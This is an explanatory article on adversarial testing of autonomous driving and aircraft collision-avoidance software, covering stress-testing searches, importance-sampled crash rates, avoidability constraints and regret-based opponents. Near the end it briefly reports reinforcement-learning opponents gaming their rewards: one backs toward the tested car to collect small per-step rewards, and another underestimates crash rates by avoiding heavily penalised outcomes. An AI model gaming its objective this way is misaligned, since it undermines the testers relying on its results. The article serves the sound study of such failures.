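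The seeds determined how the simulated pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction, with probabilities from a statistical model based on radar data from US airspace. The pilots always obeyed instructions, after a delay of 5 seconds for the first and 3 seconds for later ones.

The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. These figures aren't failure rates for ACAS X, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble and the search made up to 2,000 attempts at each. A later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in 0.017% of about 6 million encounters simulated without a search.

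The individual encounters were more useful than the counts. In one, the software told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. In another, each of three aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the software told all of them to keep the same vertical speed. The developers already knew of this rare problem and were working on it.

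Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. They ran both in parallel from the same seeds and rewarded the search when one failed and the other didn't. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. The same comparison could show whether a new version of a driving policy fails in situations that the old version handled safely.

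### From pilots to pedestrians

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk. The search controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The crashes found with deep reinforcement learning were more likely than those found with the tree search from the aircraft work. In two of the three scenarios, deep reinforcement learning also needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that the tree search needed.

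In two scenarios, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and the researchers blamed the pedestrian. In the third, the pedestrian walked almost straight ahead, and the car was at fault because it ignored people until they were on the road. This crash had by far the best score of the three, since an ordinary walk incurs almost no penalty.

The search measured improbability with a substitute for the logarithm. The Mahalanobis distance $M$ says how unusual an action is. For a single quantity, it is the number of standard deviations from the average. If actions follow a normal distribution, the true cost of an action is $M^2/2$ plus a constant. Koren and colleagues used $\log(1 + M)$ instead, and Corso and colleagues later used $M$. The choice affects which crash counts as likeliest, as a comparison of one violent movement with four mild ones shows:

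| Cost of an action | One step at $M$ = 4, three at 0 | Four steps at $M$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $M^2/2$ (true cost) | 8 | 2 |
| $M$ | 4 | 4 |
| $\log(1 + M)$ | 1.6 | 2.8 |

The four mild movements are about 400 times as likely as the violent one. But with $\log(1 + M)$, the violent movement gets a smaller penalty, so the search could return a pedestrian who lunges at the car even though a gradual drift is much more likely.

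### Twenty-five versions of one crash

Corso and colleagues showed that searching only for the most likely failures can produce a very repetitive test. In their scenario, two cars in a single lane approached a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. A failure occurred when the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the cars came within half a metre of each other. With the standard reward, the search returned 25 failures, and in every one a pedestrian moved into a stopped car.

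The researchers then added a bonus for variety. To compare two paths, they divided each into the same number of segments, took the average position in each segment, and measured how far apart the paths were on average. The bonus for a new failure was larger the further its path was from the paths of failures already found. The search ran for the same number of iterations as before.

| Failure | Standard reward | Reward for dissimilar failures |
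|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves into a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car causes a failure with a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car gets too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

The ten additional failures showed that the lead car sometimes braked too little for a pedestrian and that the second car sometimes followed too closely. Most of the list still consisted of pedestrians walking into cars, probably because the bonus measures only where people and cars went. For example, two pedestrians who walk into a stopped car from opposite sides take very different paths, but the two collisions show the same thing about the car. The bonus also lets a less likely failure rank above a more likely one, so the 25 failures are no longer the 25 most likely.

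To account for fault, Corso and colleagues ran a separate experiment with one car and one pedestrian. They counted a collision as a failure only if the car had responded improperly under RSS for more than a set share of the time steps. When an episode ended without such a failure, the penalty depended on how much of the time the car had responded improperly, and no longer on its distance from the pedestrian.

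They drew 1,000 action sequences from each trained search policy and examined the collisions. With the standard reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the RSS reward, it behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the episode. In one example, the car didn't stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

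Sensor errors chosen by the search caused that last crash. A designer would therefore need to check the software that tracks pedestrians as well as the rule for braking. Corso and colleagues left combining the two rewards to future work.

### Turning crashes into a crash rate

A list of likely failures helps a designer improve the car, but a regulator can't learn from it how often the car would crash. *Importance sampling* can estimate that rate from a test in which dangerous events are deliberately made more common than in real driving.

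Let $P(x)$ be the probability that ordinary traffic produces episode $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the test produces it. If $P(A \mid x)$ is the probability of a crash in that episode, the crash rate in ordinary traffic is

$$P(A) = \sum_x P(A \mid x)\,P(x) = \sum_x P(A \mid x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)$$

The second step multiplies and divides by $q(x)$, which turns the sum into an average over test episodes. Each crash in this average counts as $W = P(x)/q(x)$ crashes, where $W$ is called the *importance weight*. The estimate is correct on average as long as the test can produce every crash that could happen in ordinary traffic.

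Suppose the opponent in the example cuts in and brakes in half of all episodes, although only 0.5% of human drivers do so. Each resulting crash then has a weight of 0.005/0.5 = 0.01. In 1,000 episodes, the manoeuvre occurs 500 times and causes about 150 crashes, which count as 1.5 after weighting. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0015, or 1,500 crashes per million encounters, as in the opening table.

### Traffic that is hostile only at critical moments

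*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to continuous highway traffic. At each step, the simulator calculates the *criticality* of every manoeuvre available to the nearby cars. Criticality is the manoeuvre's frequency in real traffic multiplied by its probability of leading to a crash, the same product as in the opening table.

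If any manoeuvre has a criticality above a threshold, the simulator picks the car with the highest total and changes how often it performs each manoeuvre:

$$q(u) = \varepsilon\,P(u) + (1 - \varepsilon)\,\frac{V(u)}{\sum_{u'} V(u')}$$

Here $P(u)$ is the frequency of manoeuvre $u$ in real traffic, $V(u)$ is its criticality, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of ordinary driving that remains in the mixture. All the other cars drive normally. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, the value that Feng and colleagues recommend, the example becomes:

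| Manoeuvre | Share in real traffic | Share in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| Assertive cut-in | 0.09 | 0.306 | 0.29 |
| Cut in at a legal gap, then brake | 0.005 | 0.220 | 0.023 |
| Crawl ahead | 0.0049 | 0.010 | 0.51 |
| Ram | 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.007 |

The opponent now causes a crash in 8.6% of episodes, and the weights correct the estimated crash rate to the true value of 0.34%. Estimating that rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, would take about 8,700 episodes of ordinary traffic but only about 1,500 episodes with this opponent.

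The saving is much larger when a crash requires several rare manoeuvres in a row, because the weights multiply:

$$W = \prod_{k\ \text{critical}} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Three critical moments with a weight of 0.02 each multiply to 0.000008. All other moments have the same probabilities in the test as in real traffic, so they contribute a factor of 1. Altering only a few steps also keeps the weights from varying so widely that a few crashes determine the whole estimate.

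Feng and colleagues tested a rule-based car and a car trained by reinforcement learning in 400-metre episodes. The simulator altered fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the tested cars. The table shows how many episodes were needed to reach the same 30% precision.

| Tested car | Ordinary traffic | Partly hostile traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 43.9 million | 87,400 | About 500 times |
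| Trained by reinforcement learning | 141 million | 23,200 | About 6,000 times |

The trained car crashed in 4.6% of the partly hostile episodes. After weighting, its estimated rate was one crash per 1.54 million miles, compared with one per 479,000 miles for human drivers on US highways. The speed-ups are rough estimates. When the researchers repeated the test of the trained car with three values of $\varepsilon$, the average number of episodes ranged from 2,270 to 9,400, which implies speed-ups of about 15,000 to 62,000 times.

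### Training opponents to make the estimate precise

The method from 2021 uses hand-built calculations to decide how strongly to intervene. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to do this instead in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). Almost all driving data contain no information about crashes, so the team discarded the states in which no manoeuvre would noticeably change the chance of a crash. They connected the remaining states as if each directly followed the last.

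The first experiment used eight nearby cars that earned 20 points whenever the tested car crashed. Discarding the uninformative states removed 99.3% of the time steps. Trained on the remaining steps, the cars learned to cause more crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress.

For the main test, the network sets only the probability that the most critical car performs an adversarial manoeuvre. Its objective is to make the estimated crash rate as precise as possible. The variance of a single weighted result is

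$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}_q\left[I_A W^2\right] - P(A)^2$$

where $I_A$ is 1 if the episode ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The tested car and real traffic determine $P(A)$, so the network can reduce only the first term. In effect, a crash costs it $W^2$ and an episode without a crash costs nothing. Crashes with large weights are the expensive ones, and making them more common in the test lowers their weights.

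A network trained on this objective using only its own episodes can also avoid the penalty by no longer producing the heavily penalised crashes. When the researchers trained a network this way, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They therefore collected the training data with a fixed policy that performed the adversarial manoeuvre with a probability of 0.01, and corrected the reward for the difference between that policy and the network's.

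On a two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 0.321% of 3.15 million episodes with the trained opponents, or about 10,100 times. The weights of these crashes add up to about 0.5, which gives a rate of $1.58 \times 10^{-7}$ per episode, the same as in ordinary simulated traffic. At that rate, the 234 million episodes of ordinary traffic produced only about 37 crashes, so the comparison supports the overall crash rate reasonably well but provides less evidence about each type of crash.

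The number of episodes needed fell from 190 million to 91,000, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. The speed-up was about 940 times for 25 km trips and about 2,370 times for a busy roundabout in Germany.

The largest speed-ups, of about 100,000 times, came from tests in which a real car drove on two tracks in Michigan and reacted to virtual traffic. Feng and colleagues needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. They used a simplified model of human driving to keep the tests short, so the crash rates apply to that simplified traffic and not to Michigan's roads.

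### When the tested car differs from the model of it

To calculate criticality, a tester needs the probability that each manoeuvre will make the tested car crash, which is largely what the test is supposed to find out. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) gives the ideal frequency of manoeuvre $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\psi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s, a)\,\phi(a \mid s)}{V^*(s)}$$

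where $\phi$ is the frequency in real traffic, $Q^*$ is the probability of a crash after the manoeuvre and $V^*$ is the overall probability of a crash from that state. Testers approximate $Q^*$ with a *surrogate*, a simpler model of the tested car.

A poor surrogate doesn't bias the estimate, but it can make a single test misleading. Suppose the surrogate in the example always avoids a car that cuts in and brakes, so the manoeuvre's criticality is zero. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, the manoeuvre would occur in 0.25% of episodes, and each resulting crash would have a weight of 2. A test of 1,000 episodes would have a 47% chance of containing no such crash. In that case, its estimate would leave out 44% of the risk, and nothing in the results would show the omission.

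Adaptive testing is meant to keep the method efficient when the tested car differs from the surrogate. A tester can also derive test frequencies from several surrogates. The difference isn't always a serious problem. The opponents that Feng and colleagues trained against one car in 2023 also gave an accurate estimate for a second car, about 1,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic would have.

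### Rare human behaviour is the hardest to estimate

Searching for likely failures and estimating a crash rate both depend on knowing how often people do dangerous things. Those frequencies are the least certain part of any model of human behaviour, because dangerous behaviour is rare in the data. In the example, if one driver in 1,000 rammed other cars instead of one in 10,000, ramming would account for 23% of crashes instead of 3%. A model with the wrong figure would still reproduce ordinary traffic almost perfectly.

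The driving data behind the 2021 test contained about 14,000 lane changes. An event that happens in one lane change in 100,000 would most likely be absent from them. The simulator would then give it zero probability and never include it in a test. Weights can't correct this, because there would be no crashes from that event to weight.

Other choices also removed dangerous behaviour. The researchers used only data from highways in daylight and on dry roads, so the model does not cover driving at night or in the rain. Simulated cars could brake at no more than 4 m/s², half the maximum used in the earlier RSS calculation, so the simulation never includes a driver who brakes as hard as possible for debris. The researchers checked that speeds and gaps in the simulated traffic matched the recordings, but this mainly tests ordinary driving.

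A model can also overestimate how likely dangerous behaviour is. Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in which an aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another. They considered these even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots receive an early alert about nearby traffic and the simulated pilots didn't. The pedestrian model for the crosswalk had a similar gap. On average, a simulated pedestrian kept the same speed and direction whatever the car did, so stopping to let the car pass counted as improbable.

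Learned models of traffic may eventually supply better probabilities. In a 2026 survey, Rahmani and colleagues report that rule-based models reproduce overall traffic patterns but struggle with the full range of individual behaviour. Many researchers now train models on recorded driving instead. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, minimises the average error over all recorded actions. A manoeuvre that makes up one action in a million hardly affects that average, so a model can fit the recordings very well and still be wrong about the manoeuvre's probability by a factor of ten.

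Some newer test generators don't estimate probabilities. The one Nie and colleagues published in 2025, for example, scores realism with a penalty. Such a penalty can help exclude absurd behaviour, but testers can't calculate importance weights from it, so they can't use the crashes to estimate a real-world crash rate.

Importance weights let a tester check how much an uncertain frequency affects the estimated crash rate without running new simulations. Each recorded crash has the weight $P(x)/q(x)$, so the tester only has to change $P(x)$ and recalculate the weights. In the example, making ramming ten times as common raises the estimate from 0.34% to 0.43%. If a plausible change to the frequency of one rare manoeuvre doubled the estimate, better data on that manoeuvre would be more useful than another million episodes.

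## Rewarding only failures the ego agent could have avoided

Even a likely crash may be one the ego agent could not have prevented, such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car. Testers have built avoidability into the objective in three ways. They check each crash against a rule before rewarding the opponent for it, they keep the opponent out of situations no driver could escape, or they reward the opponent for the gap between the ego agent's return and a better driver's.

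### Checking each collision against a rule

Dynasto, the system whose safe-distance rule came up earlier, takes the first approach. Humeniuk and colleagues wrote its checks in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. A collision is invalid if, at any moment before it, the adversary did one of these things:

- cut in ahead of the ego car at less than the safe distance
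- braked ahead of the ego car in the same lane at less than the safe distance
- accelerated behind the ego car in the same lane

Any other collision is valid and earns the adversary 30 points. For an invalid collision, the adversary loses one point for every 5 m by which it broke the safe distance. That distance is 10 m when both cars travel at 25 m/s, so at that speed the adversary loses at most 2 points.

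A safe-distance rule doesn't show whether the ego car could have avoided a crash, and these rules have other gaps. They cover the whole episode up to the collision, so one close cut-in at the start would disqualify an unrelated crash much later. The third rule also discards crashes that the ego car causes by swinging into the adversary's lane just ahead of it while the adversary is accelerating. Humeniuk and colleagues calibrated the rules on only 50 scenarios that they had labelled by hand, so they could have missed such cases.

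Dynasto then looks for more failures by changing how the episode begins. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters its best candidates, varies the cars' starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds. The adversary replays actions that caused a valid failure during its training, while the ego car responds to the new situation. Dynasto applies the same rules to the result.

The team tested two ego cars on a simulated two-lane highway, gave every method 4,000 test runs and counted the distinct valid failures. An adversary designed by Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella, which earns the same reward for every collision, found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm that fixed an adversary's whole sequence of actions in advance, even though a fixed sequence can't respond to the ego car. A learned adversary with the validity rule in its reward found more than the genetic algorithm,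 and the full method found 60–70% more than that adversary.

So rewarding the right failures helped more than the ability to react. The comparison is a little unfair to the adversary rewarded for every collision, though, because the researchers scored it by a rule that was never part of its training. It may well have caused more collisions in total.

The valid failures were at least useful. Humeniuk and colleagues described each as a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking and a collision, and grouped similar sequences. This reduced about 200 failures per ego car to about 12 patterns. In some, the ego car didn't brake for a slowing car ahead. In others, it changed lanes without enough room, or copied the adversary's lane change and hit the adversary.

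### How much depends on the safe distance

An adversary that earns 30 points just outside the safe distance and loses points just inside it will tend to learn cut-ins close to the limit. If the 10 m limit leaves only 5 m of clear road, as in the earlier comparison with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, an ego car at 25 m/s covers that gap in 0.2 s, the reaction time the rule allows. If the car needs 0.5 s to react, it will hit an opponent that brakes as hard as it does, and the crash will count as valid.

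A tester who considers 0.5 s a fair response time should use a safe distance of 17.5 m. Every crash after a cut-in between 10 m and 17.5 m then becomes invalid. Relabelling the recorded crashes is quick, but it doesn't fully repair the test, because the adversary learned cut-ins that no longer count. If relabelling removes most of the failures, the tester should retrain the adversary.

### Keeping the encounter physically solvable

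ScenePilot puts avoidability into a constraint on the opponents. Ruan and colleagues distinguish four kinds of encounter:

- ordinary driving, far from any limit
- extreme manoeuvres near the physical limits, which a test tends to produce when physics is its only constraint
- encounters at the edge of what the tested car can handle, which a test produces when the car's own ability is the constraint
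- the *boundary band*, in which a crash is physically avoidable but the tested car crashes anyway

ScenePilot aims for the boundary band by solving

$$\max_{\pi} J_\phi(\pi) \quad \text{such that } J_\sigma(\pi) \geq \varepsilon$$

where $\pi$ is the policy of the surrounding vehicles. At each step, $\phi$ is the estimated risk that the ego car will crash, and a small neural network learns to predict it during the test. The score $\sigma$ measures physical feasibility, and $J_\phi$ and $J_\sigma$ are the discounted totals of the two quantities over an episode.

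The feasibility score starts from the safe distances of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety but removes their caution. Both cars respond instantly and brake as hard as they can. For a car following another at speeds $v_r$ and $v_f$, with maximum braking $b_r$ and $b_f$, the gap must be at least

$$\frac{v_r^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

A second condition covers cases where the cars would touch before they stop. The score is also higher when the cars could move further apart sideways before impact. A negative score is meant to indicate that no braking or steering would prevent the collision.

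Ruan and colleagues chose the physical limits in this calculation, which let the ego car brake at up to 3 m/s² and the other cars at up to 4 m/s². At 25 m/s, the first term is 104 m and the second is 78 m, so the ego car needs a gap of 26 m. In the earlier example, an opponent cuts in 20 m ahead and brakes. The crash is a valid failure under Dynasto's rule, but under ScenePilot's limits the ego car couldn't have prevented it by braking alone. An ego car that could brake at 8 m/s² and responded instantly would need no gap. ScenePilot therefore probably excludes some crashes that a real car could avoid.

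This constraint would be too weak if it applied only on average, as would a minimum on the opponent's own return. So whenever the feasibility score is below $\varepsilon$, or is about to fall below it, the training objective is only to raise the score, regardless of risk.

Ruan and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ during training. In some of the scenarios, the collision rate fell steadily as the ego car got more room to escape:

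| Required feasibility, $\varepsilon$ | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 37.6% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 25.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 10.7% |
| 0.3 to 0.35 | 7.0% |
| 0.35 | 0% |

A tester learns more from this profile than from a single rate. A crash in the fourth row is much stronger evidence against the ego car than a crash in the first, where even a very good driver would have had little margin.

### What ScenePilot's results support

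The main result is a collision rate of 89.3%, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the best of seven other generators. For each route, Ruan and colleagues measured these rates only on the ten most dangerous of 3,000 training episodes, which they replayed with three ego cars.

Each of those ego cars also observed only four numbers: the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, its rate of turn, and whether a vehicle was in front of it. It therefore couldn't detect a car approaching from the side. In a separate test with 100 left turns across traffic, the episodes caused crashes in 11% of runs with CARLA's built-in autopilot, 15% and 16% with two neural-network planners, and 57–88% with the three simple ego cars.

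Outside the last 0.8 seconds before a collision, ChatScene's episodes contained far more physically infeasible moments than ScenePilot's. But ScenePilot had an advantage because it had trained on the feasibility score used for this comparison, and ChatScene hadn't. The rule-trained adversaries had a similar advantage in the Dynasto comparison.

The feasibility score also uses the true positions of the cars, whether or not the ego car could observe them, so it can count a crash as avoidable when the driver could not have known to avoid it. If a child is hidden behind a parked van, braking a second earlier may be physically possible, but only a driver who already knew about the child would do it. A fair standard for avoidability gives the better driver the same observations as the ego agent.

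Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned one of the ego cars on ScenePilot's episodes, then tested it on routes it hadn't trained on. Its collision rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%, or to 13.4% when it was fine-tuned on ChatScene's episodes instead. The car still observed only four numbers, so most of the crashes were avoidable even with such poor information. It might have avoided some of them by hardly driving, because long fine-tuning can teach a car to stop. To limit this, the team picked the saved version with the fewest collisions among those that completed more than 30% of the route, which is a lenient threshold.

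### FREA's region of escapable states

Ruan and colleagues contrast their physical limit with an earlier method, FREA, whose limit they describe as dependent on the tested controller. That isn't quite how its designers define it. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, start from the states in which *some* policy could keep the ego car safe:

$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi} \max_{t} h(s_t)$$

Here $h$ is −1 while the ego car is more than a threshold distance from every other vehicle, and positive otherwise. The maximum is taken over the moments of the drive and the minimum over possible drivers, so $V^*(s)$ is the highest value of $h$ that the best possible driver would reach from state $s$. If $V^*(s)$ is zero or less, some driver could continue from $s$ while staying more than the threshold distance from every other vehicle. The set of such states is the *largest feasible region*.

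Nobody can try every policy, so Chen and colleagues estimate the region from recordings of several driving algorithms, with a training method that gives more weight to better outcomes. They used several because a single controller would reveal only part of the region. But an escape that none of the recorded algorithms performed is hard to learn from these data. In practice the region depends on a few controllers, so FREA falls somewhere between its own definition and the description by Ruan and colleagues.

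The opponents pursue their adversarial reward while the ego car is inside the region, and otherwise try to bring it back in. The table compares these opponents with opponents that had no such constraint and with opponents that received a fixed penalty when the ego car left the region. Each cell gives two results, one for junctions in each of two simulated towns.

| Opponents | Collision rate | Infeasible ratio |
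|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 37.5% / 30.0% | 35.6% / 51.2% |
| Fixed penalty | 11.3% / 24.3% | 34.9% / 45.4% |
| FREA | 5.0% / 5.7% | 31.1% / 27.2% |

The infeasible ratio measures how much the ego car was outside the region. In the first town, it hardly changed while collisions fell by almost 90%. If the region contained exactly the states from which a crash is avoidable, a car outside it would be certain to crash, so a ratio of 31% would be hard to reconcile with a collision rate of 5%. The mismatch arises partly because coming within the threshold distance counts as a violation even if nobody crashes. The estimate of the region is probably also too pessimistic in places. Chen and colleagues report that it varies with the training settings, which they attribute mainly to limited data.

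Because FREA causes so few collisions, it is better suited to producing near misses than crashes. Tests with FREA can still distinguish between driving systems. In a second comparison, the ego car in the table crashed in 4% of runs, while a learned planner called PlanT crashed in 10% against the same opponents.

### Adding a model of realistic traffic

A situation that the ego car can escape may still be unrealistic, and Chen and colleagues note that FREA's opponents often break traffic rules. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines the same kind of region with a model trained on recorded human driving to predict a vehicle's next action. Each action is one of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and rate of turn. Twice a second, the opponent looks at the 20 actions with the highest predicted probability and takes the one that brings it closest to the ego car, unless that would leave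 the ego car with no escape.

Cui and colleagues judged 1,000 scenarios from Waymo's recordings in two stages. They first had the ego car replay its recorded path without reacting, and counted collisions. They then had a learned planner drive the ego car, and counted the scenarios it could handle, which they call the *solution rate*. ADV-BMT, another generator in the comparison, caused the most collisions and had the lowest solution rate.

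| Generator | Collision rate, replayed ego car | Solution rate, planner |
|---|---|---|
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| SaFeR without the feasible region | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% |

Removing the feasible region raised the collision rate by 6.6 percentage points but lowered the share of solvable scenarios by 33.8 points, which is a poor tradeoff for almost any test.

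If the planner solves a scenario, the crash was avoidable, but if it fails, a better planner might still have succeeded. The collision rate has a more serious limitation as a test result, because it comes from a car that can't react, and nobody wants to test such a car. If the planner were the ego agent, it would fail only 13.5% of the scenarios, and those are the ones most likely to be impossible. A tester needs scenarios in which the ego agent fails and some other driver succeeds, so the two stages should use different drivers that can both react.

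Reducing the number of permitted actions from 20 to 10 lowered the collision rate to 20.3%. Increasing it to 50 raised the rate only to 79.4% and tripled the mismatch with human speeds. Even with 20, the limit applies to each step separately, so an opponent can pick the twentieth most likely action every time and stay within it. The resulting drive as a whole may be one that the model would almost never produce.

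### Regret

Rules and constraints divide crashes into avoidable and unavoidable ones. Regret, which one of the opponents in the coin game maximised, measures how much better the ego agent could have done. Using the earlier notation, in which $J(\pi, \nu)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ against opponent $\nu$, the opponent maximises

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \nu) - J(\pi_{ego}, \nu)$$

In the example with five manoeuvres, this is the difference between the first two columns of figures:

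| Manoeuvre | Best return | Ego agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Assertive cut-in | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Cut in at a legal gap, then brake | 8.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Crawl ahead | −5 | −6 | 1 |
| Ram | −5 | −5 | 0 |

Ramming the ego agent earns the opponent nothing, because an ideal driver would have done no better. The opponent cuts in and brakes instead, and the tester doesn't have to find a suitable weight first.

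A tester doesn't normally have the column of best returns. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) estimates it with a second learning agent. Its method, PAIRED, generates tasks for training. In one example, a robot has to find its way through a maze to a goal. An adversary builds each maze by placing the robot, then the goal, then the walls one at a time.

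If the adversary's reward is minus the robot's return, its best maze is one with the goal walled in. Every robot scores zero there, and none learns anything. Dennis and colleagues found the same problem with a simulated hopping robot whose joints the adversary could twist. They raised the adversary's strength from a tenth of the robot's to equal to it, at which point the adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there.

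In PAIRED, a second robot, the *antagonist*, attempts the same task, and the adversary's reward is the antagonist's return minus the first robot's. The adversary gains nothing by walling in the goal, since both robots then fail. It is rewarded only for tasks that the antagonist can do and the first robot can't. Robots trained this way solved 40% and 18% of trials in two difficult hand-designed mazes, compared with 10% and 0% for robots trained against the reward-minimising adversary.

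Regret also favours easy tasks. The antagonist gets more reward for reaching the goal quickly, so among the mazes that defeat the first robot, the adversary gets the most reward for the simplest one. ScenePilot searches near the physical limit, where escape is barely possible, whereas regret is largest where a competent driver would have had no trouble. High-regret failures are probably more useful for a first test of a driving policy, because nobody can blame them on the assumed strength of the brakes.

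### Where an estimate of regret goes wrong

The antagonist may drive poorly, which makes the estimated regret too low. In the example, the best return after the cut-in and braking is 8.5, but suppose the antagonist has only learned to earn 4. The estimated regret is then 1, so the opponent switches to the assertive cut-in and the test no longer finds the most informative failure. The antagonist has to earn more than 5 for the opponent to keep choosing the braking manoeuvre. This error is hard to notice because a weak antagonist and a faultless ego agent both produce low regret. One check is to test a deliberately bad ego agent. If its regret is also low, the antagonist is too weak.

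Luck can also make the estimated regret too high. Dennis and colleagues run each agent several times, then subtract the ego agent's average return from the antagonist's *best* return. They found that this reduced noise, but it can overestimate regret when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a situation ends in a crash half the time however well anyone drives, and a trip returns 1 without a crash and 0 with one. In four attempts, the antagonist has a 94% chance of avoiding a crash at least once, so its best return averages 0.94. The ego agent's return averages 0.5. The estimated regret is therefore 0.44, though the true regret is zero. Using the antagonist's average return instead of its best removes this bias.

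Regret also depends on everything in the ego agent's reward. A slow but safe trip has positive regret if a faster one was possible, so an opponent may look for situations in which the ego agent is merely slow. Dennis and colleagues prove a result that indicates when slow trips shouldn't dominate. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, a policy that minimises its worst regret will do so too, provided that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns within either group. The result concerns training, but the condition is also a useful check on a test's reward. If safe trips earn 5 to 10 and crashes earn −10 to −6, the gap is 11 and the spreads are 5 and 4, so the condition holds. If some crashes earn 3, the gap is only 2, and lost time could count for more than a collision.

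Unlike a maze, which is the same for both robots, an opponent on the road reacts to whoever is driving. It could learn to ram every car except one that first drifts left twice. The antagonist would learn to drift left twice, so its return would be high and the ego agent's regret would be very large, even though no reasonable driver would have found the escape. A tester can guard against this by having the antagonist face a replay of the opponent's actions from the ego agent's episode. The replayed opponent can't respond to a signal, but it can't respond to anything else either, so some of the escapes may be artificial. It is worth checking how the antagonist escaped, with or without the replay.

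### Unavoidable crashes still injure people

All these methods discard unavoidable crashes on purpose, including ones whose severity would show real differences between cars. Suppose a car pulls out and stops across the road, 20 m ahead of an ego car travelling at 20 m/s. Stopping at 8 m/s² takes 25 m, so without room to swerve the ego car can't avoid the crash, but its impact speed depends on how soon it brakes:

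| Ego car | Impact speed | Energy at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes after 0.2 s | 12 m/s | 36% |
| Brakes after 0.5 s | 15.5 m/s | 60% |
| Doesn't brake | 20 m/s | 100% |

A feasibility constraint excludes all three crashes from the test, and under a rule that assigns fault to the other car, the opponent earns no reward for causing them. Chen and colleagues' results with FREA suggest that the excluded crashes are often severe, because opponents without the constraint caused many more severe collisions.

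Regret can keep such cases if the ego agent's reward depends on the severity of a crash. Suppose the ego agent's penalty is 10 points times the energy in the last column. The car that doesn't brake scores −10 and the best driver in the table scores −3.6, so the regret is 6.4. With a fixed penalty for any crash, the regret would be zero.

A tester who uses a rule or a constraint can instead run a separate test of unavoidable crashes and score it by impact speed. The tester can start with the crashes that a validity rule discards, since the simulator has already produced them. Watching a sample of them also shows how often the rule discards crashes that the ego car caused.

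## Checking how far a test result can be trusted

If the ego agent fails in only 1% of test episodes, it may be safe. But the opponent may have learned badly, or its objective may never reward the behaviour that would expose the ego agent's weaknesses. The failure rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Wachi's ego car failed in either 5.4% or 78.1% of episodes under the same objective, depending on how the opponent had trained.

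### Is the training or the objective at fault?

A tester who suspects a particular weakness can script a manoeuvre that exploits it, run it against the ego agent and calculate the reward the opponent would have received. In the example with five manoeuvres, an opponent that pursues only its own reward gets less for braking after the legal cut-in than for the assertive cut-in. More training won't make it prefer braking, so the tester has to change the objective. With an adversarial reward at $\alpha = 10$, braking gets the higher reward, and an opponent that still prefers the assertive cut-in hasn't learned to maximise its reward.

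A tester who doesn't suspect a particular weakness can run a more general check by training an opponent, with the same settings, against a deliberately flawed ego agent. *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that plants faults modelled on real ones from reinforcement learning projects. The flawed agents made it possible to tell strong test generators from weak ones.

The flaw planted in a copy of the ego agent to test the opponent should be one that ordinary traffic rarely exposes. For example, the copy could ignore a car for half a second after that car changes lanes. An inability to brake would be too easy to find, because even a random opponent would expose it. If the trained opponent misses the planted flaw, a low failure rate for the real ego agent is weak evidence that the agent is safe. If the opponent finds it, the search can find flaws of roughly that difficulty,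 though perhaps not subtler ones.

### Learning curves and seeds

A learning curve shows how an opponent's results change during training. The tester should plot the opponent's return and the number of failures separately, because one can rise while the other falls.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) trained an opponent to make TransFuser, a neural-network driver, hit the car in front of it in the CARLA simulator. The reward at each step was 1 divided by the distance between the cars, or a million for a collision. On a route with a left turn, the opponent steadily reduced the distance but caused fewer collisions than random actions did. It had learned to move backwards towards the tested car, which earned a small reward at every step but rarely led to a crash.

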